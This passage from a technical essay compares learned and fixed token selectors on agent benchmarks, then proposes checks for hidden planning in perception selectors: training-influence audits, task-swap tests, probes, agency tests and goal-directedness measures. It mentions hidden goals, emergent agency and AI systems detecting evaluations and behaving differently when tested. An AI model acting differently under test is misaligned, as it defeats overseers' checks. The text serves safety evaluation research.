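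The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The second column is the unweighted average over SWE-bench Verified, a set of command-line tasks and three kinds of simulated customer service. The first five rows share a compute limit of about half what full indexing uses.

| How the system decides | SWE-bench Verified | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed IndexCache pattern | 27.0 | 37.6 |
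| Written rule triggered by tool events | 29.4 | 39.2 |
| Supervised router | 30.4 | 41.2 |
| Learner with immediate feedback only | 30.6 | 40.4 |
| AIR | 32.4 | 41.5 |
| Every indexer runs | 31.6 | 41.9 |
| LongCat's fixed reuse across layers | 31.4 | 42.2 |

On software repairs, crediting choices for their delayed effects adds 1.8 percentage points over immediate feedback, or nine tasks out of 500. Across all five tests, the supervised router achieves more than nine-tenths of AIR's gain without crediting delayed effects. LongCat's fixed method does slightly better than the router and takes about as long as AIR per solved software repair. A designer could avoid training this component on final task reward with little or no loss in performance.

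AIR beat the best fixed IndexCache pattern in 37 of 50 combinations of model, context length and test, tied in 7 and lost in 6. On one small model with shorter contexts, no learned controller met the compute limit on validation data, so the researchers' procedure defaulted to a fixed pattern. This is a practical way to satisfy Branwen's first condition, because the agent doesn't have to learn when to stop acting if its developers can test it and switch it off.

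*Spin* (Fu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rule instead of a trained controller. The program keeps a running average of each token's past indexer scores and skips blocks of text that have recently scored low. It uses 5% of its budget on random blocks, in case a skipped block has become important.

They tested this at three text lengths, from 256,000 to one million tokens, on MRCRv2, a difficult benchmark that requires finding several items in a long text. The margins of error were 0.9 to 1.5 points.

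- Skipping 20% or 30% of blocks caused no loss beyond the margin of error.
- Skipping 40% lowered the score by 1.4 to 2.6 points, which is around or just beyond that margin.
- Skipping 50% lowered it by 3.3 to 4.8 points.

Without the random blocks, skipping 30% lowered scores by 3.0 to 5.7 points, and skipping half lowered them by as much as 19.8. Fu and colleagues found that raising the random share to between 20% and 30% kept quality close to the original even when the program skipped half the blocks. As with the random light curtains, sampling a small share at random protects against the selector's mistakes. Here it required no extra compute, because the random blocks replaced others in the same budget.

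Skipping 30% of blocks increased total output by only 4.4%. The fastest setting skipped about 57% overall, with a larger budget for unpredictable layers, and increased total output by 13.9%. The rule relies on past scores, so it can't predict a sudden change in what matters.

### Looks, arithmetic and latency

A selector can use fewer looks without doing less arithmetic, as the calculation with expensive block looks shows. Even when it reduces both, it can take longer, because fixed looks can run at the same time, while adaptive looks have to wait for earlier results. The table shows the most rounds the grid can require for each number of looks that can run at once, not counting the time needed to choose them.

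| Strategy | Total looks | Rounds, one look at a time | Rounds, seven at once | Rounds, 63 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scan | 63 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| Adaptive, choosing each look separately | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Adaptive, in two batches | 14 | 14 | 2 | 2 |

The two-batch search checks seven blocks, then seven cells in the block that contains the object. In the worst case it needs the same number of looks as the other adaptive search, though it needs more on average. Because it responds to results only once, it leaves much less room for a plan to develop from look to look. For a system with parallel hardware, it is a good compromise between a fixed scan and a selector that chooses every look.

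The best method for reducing one user's latency can also differ from the best method for increasing total output across many users. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with texts of 10,000 tokens, IndexCache at 1 in 4 increased speed by 19.1% for a single request, and adding Dilbaz and colleagues' overlapping method raised this to 27.3%. With 64 requests running together, IndexCache alone increased total output by 6.1%, but the combination increased it by only 2.7%. Overlapping does the same amount of indexer arithmetic but runs it when the hardware would otherwise be partly idle, and a busy server has little such time.

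Selection may also be a small part of the whole job. Branwen uses Amdahl's law to argue that slow human supervisors limit how fast an AI system can run, and the law applies to selectors too. If selection takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole system speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

AIR halves the indexing work compared with running every indexer, but complete tasks run only 1.05 to 1.11 times as fast because much of the time goes to tools, the environment and simulated users. If halving the work gives a speed-up of 1.05, indexing took about a tenth of the time, so even a selector that took no time would make the agent only about 1.1 times as fast.

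## How could one check that a component, or the system around it, is not planning?

A designer who has restricted a selector still needs to check whether the restriction prevents planning. Inspecting the selector alone isn't enough, because a component that doesn't plan can be part of a system that does.

### Harmless parts, agentic whole

A system can plan even when every check on its camera finds no planning. For example, the camera may have no policy of its own and turn to whatever angle it receives from a language model that plans several looks ahead.

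Two components can also form a planner together when neither looks like one alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The *critic* predicts the reward each action would bring and is trained only for accuracy. The *actor* takes the action with the highest prediction. A diagram of the system shows an incentive to influence the world if it treats the pair as one decision-maker, but not if it treats the critic as the only decision-maker.

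A selector can have the same structure. One network predicts how likely the final answer is to be right after each possible look, and a one-line rule takes the look with the highest prediction. Although the network only forecasts and the rule only compares numbers, together they act on a learned value estimate, as Loisy and Eloy's trained searcher does.

Later training can also remove a restriction that has already been checked. Suppose a team trains a selector to find the object's exact cell on the next look, then freezes it. Later, another team unfreezes everything and trains the whole system end to end on the final answer. The original objective now determines only the parameters' starting values. In the 64-cell grid with eight looks, the selector would get more reward by starting with blocks than by trying to find the exact cell on the next look. A fixed scan order written into the software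 would stay the same, because no trainable parameter controls it.

### How agency could arise without anyone adding it

Bengio and colleagues discuss how a system trained only to answer questions could still become agentic. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, like the earlier one about a bank failure, opposite answers could each come true if published. Training for accuracy doesn't determine which answer the system gives, so something else in the network would. Their design therefore requires every query to have exactly one correct answer.

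An information score leaves a similar gap. At the start of a search in the grid, all eight blocks have the same expected gain. The selector therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of freedom in choosing among them, and could consistently favour certain blocks without lowering its score. A written rule for ties, such as taking the lowest-numbered block, removes that freedom.

Their system also keeps no memory between queries, and a selector needs none between searches. A developer can test whether a selector retains any by running it on the same recordings in two different orders. If the selector makes no random choices, its looks at each recording should be identical in both runs.

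Bengio and colleagues also argue that hidden goals are unlikely because they make a theory's description longer. If a goal adds 10 bits, the theory's prior probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Planning would also use computation that the network needs for accurate prediction. The argument is more convincing for a predictor than for a selector, because a hidden goal doesn't help a theory explain a fixed dataset. In a selector, a search procedure could replace many separate habits and make the description shorter, as Hubinger and colleagues argued. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on emergent agency.

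In *Safety from Honesty*, any agency the system needs sits in explicit code called a *scaffold*, which also screens actions. The scaffold blocks any action that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with abstaining. For example, if flying a drone closer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the action.

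For a selector, the scaffold could be the short written rule described earlier for choosing among predicted looks. A rule that searches five looks ahead still plans, but people can inspect its plans as long as the predictor doesn't contain a hidden value estimate. The paper's guarantees don't cover agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, and the paper leaves open whether several interacting predictors would remain safe.

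### Tracing what has shaped the selector

The four checks that follow are constructions for the selectors discussed here, not established protocols, although the last one borrows a published technique.

The most direct check is to list everything that has ever changed the selector's parameters and determine whether each item depends on success at the final task. Part of this can be automated. The developer changes the labels for the final task, runs one training update, and compares the selector's parameters with those from an update using the original labels. Under decoupled training, the two sets of parameters should be identical. They may still diverge over a hundred updates if the selector imitates a model that is still being trained on the task, so the comparison should also include a longer run.

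Comparing updates misses influences that don't pass through an update. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. If a developer uses this method on 20 systems and ranks them by their final answers, each round overwrites four selectors. The task reward then shapes the selectors even if none receives a gradient from it. The list of influences therefore has to include copying and the choice among saved versions.

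Even a complete list can't show that the selector doesn't plan, because the selector may have started as a pretrained model that could already plan, or may have acquired the ability by accident. But tests of behaviour can't easily replace the list, since *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that its own condition on training, consequence-invariance, is difficult to certify from the outside.

### Changing the task

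A behavioural test can still reveal an influence that the list missed. A developer could train the system twice on the same recordings, once to count people and once to read signs, and compare which parts of new recordings the two selectors pick. A fixed scan or a hand-written saliency program should make identical selections both times.

Selectors trained on the same task also vary by chance, so the developer needs to train several on each task and compare them. Suppose each selector picks 8 of 64 cells. Two random selections would share one cell on average. If selectors trained on the same task share seven cells and those trained on different tasks share three, the task is probably influencing the selection.

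An easier version of this test keeps one trained selector and replaces only the downstream model. If the selector's choices of where to look change, the downstream model must be sending it information while the system runs. This would detect a language model directing the camera, which a test of the camera alone would miss.

This check detects whether the task influences where a selector looks, not whether the selector plans. A one-step selector that ranks crops by their relevance to a question doesn't plan, but it will look in different places when the question changes, as it should. A selector that pursued the same unwanted goal in both tasks could also pass the check.

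### Offering a look that pays off later

To test for planning itself, the developer can offer the selector a look that is useful only because of the looks that follow. The XOR example suits this test because the bits X and Y are useful only together, and the selector can look at a weak hint instead. The developer varies how many looks the selector has left and records its first choice.

| Selector | First choice with two looks left | First choice with one look left |
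|---|---|---|
| One-step | Hint | Hint |
| Habit of reading X first | X | X |
| Looks ahead | X or Y | Hint |

With one look left, the hint is the better choice. Only a selector that takes the second look into account should switch.

For this test, the selector has to receive the number of remaining looks as an input. The developer should confirm that the system can combine X and Y when someone else chooses the looks, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the system didn't understand the scene. The scenes should be unlike those in training, because a selector could have learned a separate habit for each number of remaining looks.

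A selector that plans can still choose the hint. It may be pursuing something other than the right answer, in which case X doesn't help it. It may also plan only in some kinds of scenes, or look further ahead when the stakes are higher.

### Probing for later looks

A developer with access to the selector's internal activity can use a linear probe to test whether the activity during one look predicts where the selector will look two or three steps later. Bush and colleagues used such probes to find planned routes in their Sokoban network. The developer should compare the result with a probe that receives only the selector's inputs, since some later looks are easy to predict from the scene.

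Predicting a component's later looks from its internal activity isn't enough to show that it plans. A program that visits places in order of saliency doesn't plan, but its map still shows where it will look second and third. The developer therefore has to change the activity as well. In a pure ranking, lowering the second place's score leaves the first look unchanged. But if a planner chose the first look to prepare for the second, making the second look less valuable should sometimes change the first.

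A linear probe can miss a plan that the network encodes nonlinearly. It also needs to be tested on inputs that trigger planning. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a chess network by selecting unusually hard positions. A developer who tested a selector only on easy images might miss any planning it does on harder ones. Hand-written selectors may have no hidden activations to probe, but developers can inspect their code.

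### Would the system adapt?

Kenton and colleagues use the idea behind changing the task to define an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe very well, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds it with probability

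0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes how the world works:

1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this. The mouse starts going left, so its movement is a decision.
2. Make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. It changes direction again.
3. Make finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then change the ice. The mouse no longer responds, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

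For a selector, the experimenter could reverse a camera's motor so that "left" turns it right, or change which views help the final answer. But a selector with frozen parameters may not adapt to either change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat doesn't adapt either. If someone converts its heater into a cooler, it carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its design process. They treat most trained policies the same way.

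The verdict therefore usually applies to the selector together with its training, and testing it properly could require retraining the selector after every change. A frozen selector that searches over its next ten looks might count as a non-agent on its own, so the test could miss planning that happens after deployment.

The method also needs a list of variables, a way to intervene on each one, and a distinction between ordinary variables and the *mechanisms* that govern them. The result depends on which variables are listed, so if the list leaves out the final score, the algorithm may label the crop's contents as the selector's goal.

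Kenton and colleagues use the method to re-examine a recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which is scored on predicted clicks. If the developer trained the click predictor on users' past reactions to recommendations, a change in how recommendations shift opinions would change the predictions and then the policy. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the predictor was trained this way, so a designer who relies on the diagram has to know what the predictor was trained on. Kenton and colleagues' other examples include actor-critic systems and a robot that assists a person, but no perception module.

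### How well does a goal predict the looks?

*Safety from Honesty* suggests that intention can be recognised statistically when a system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea to develop *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

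For a single choice among n options, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

Here s is what the system observes, d is the option it takes, and E averages over its actual behaviour. The model π_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility measures how well the goal under test is met. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and when β is large, the best option is almost certain. Trying every β allows for systems that pursue the goal imperfectly.

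Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability, using natural logarithms, is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

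A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. This is useful for checking selectors, because a camera that reliably turned away from a loading bay would score as high as one that reliably watched it.

But a high score doesn't show planning, because the mouse reaches the maximum with a single choice, and a one-step selector could do the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant target only through some nearer variable, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the nearer variable as toward the target. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in variables close to the selector, but can't infer from that evidence that the selector has a long horizon.

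The evaluator has to choose which outcomes to measure and be able to run other policies in the same environment. Running other policies is practical with stored images but harder with a camera in a busy building. Any selector without randomness is perfectly "goal-directed" toward the coordinates it outputs, so measuring it against those coordinates would reveal nothing. A selector that avoids the loading bay may get a low score for goal-directedness if the evaluator doesn't think to measure the loading bay.

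MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4 × 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They didn't test it on a perception module. As they enlarged the goal region, the score of the best policy for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The same problem should arise when an evaluator tests a selector on images where almost any crop will do.

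They also ran a version that searches for the goal by training a small network to represent it. Its scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, and the network could represent that narrower goal. But with the smallest region, the search scored only 34.3, while the stated goal scored 37.8. The search can stop before it finds the best explanation, so its result is only a lower bound.

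### How far a negative result reaches

If a selector passes all these tests, the evaluator has found no planning under the tested conditions. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of scenes. If a selector planned in 1% of scenes, a test of 300 independent scenes would miss it about 5% of the time. Finding no planning in 300 scenes is therefore reasonable evidence that the selector plans in fewer than 1% of similar scenes. It is weak evidence about different scenes, and a selector that planned in 1% of a million daily looks would still do so 10,000 times a day.

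The evaluator should also run the same tests on a system known to plan, such as a selector trained on the final reward until it reliably solves new XOR scenes. If the tests don't detect planning in that system, passing them is no evidence that a component isn't planning.

Larger models may behave differently when they are being tested. *Safety from Honesty* cites evidence that AI systems are becoming able to detect evaluations and adjust to them. A small network that ranks image crops probably can't do this, but a language model that zooms in on images while it reasons might. Mixing test scenes into ordinary use would make them harder to recognise.

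A useful report of a negative result would therefore be specific, such as "no response to payoffs two looks ahead in 300 indoor scenes, with up to six looks per scene". Anyone who later fine-tunes the selector, raises its limit to twenty looks or connects it to a new planner would have to rerun the tests.
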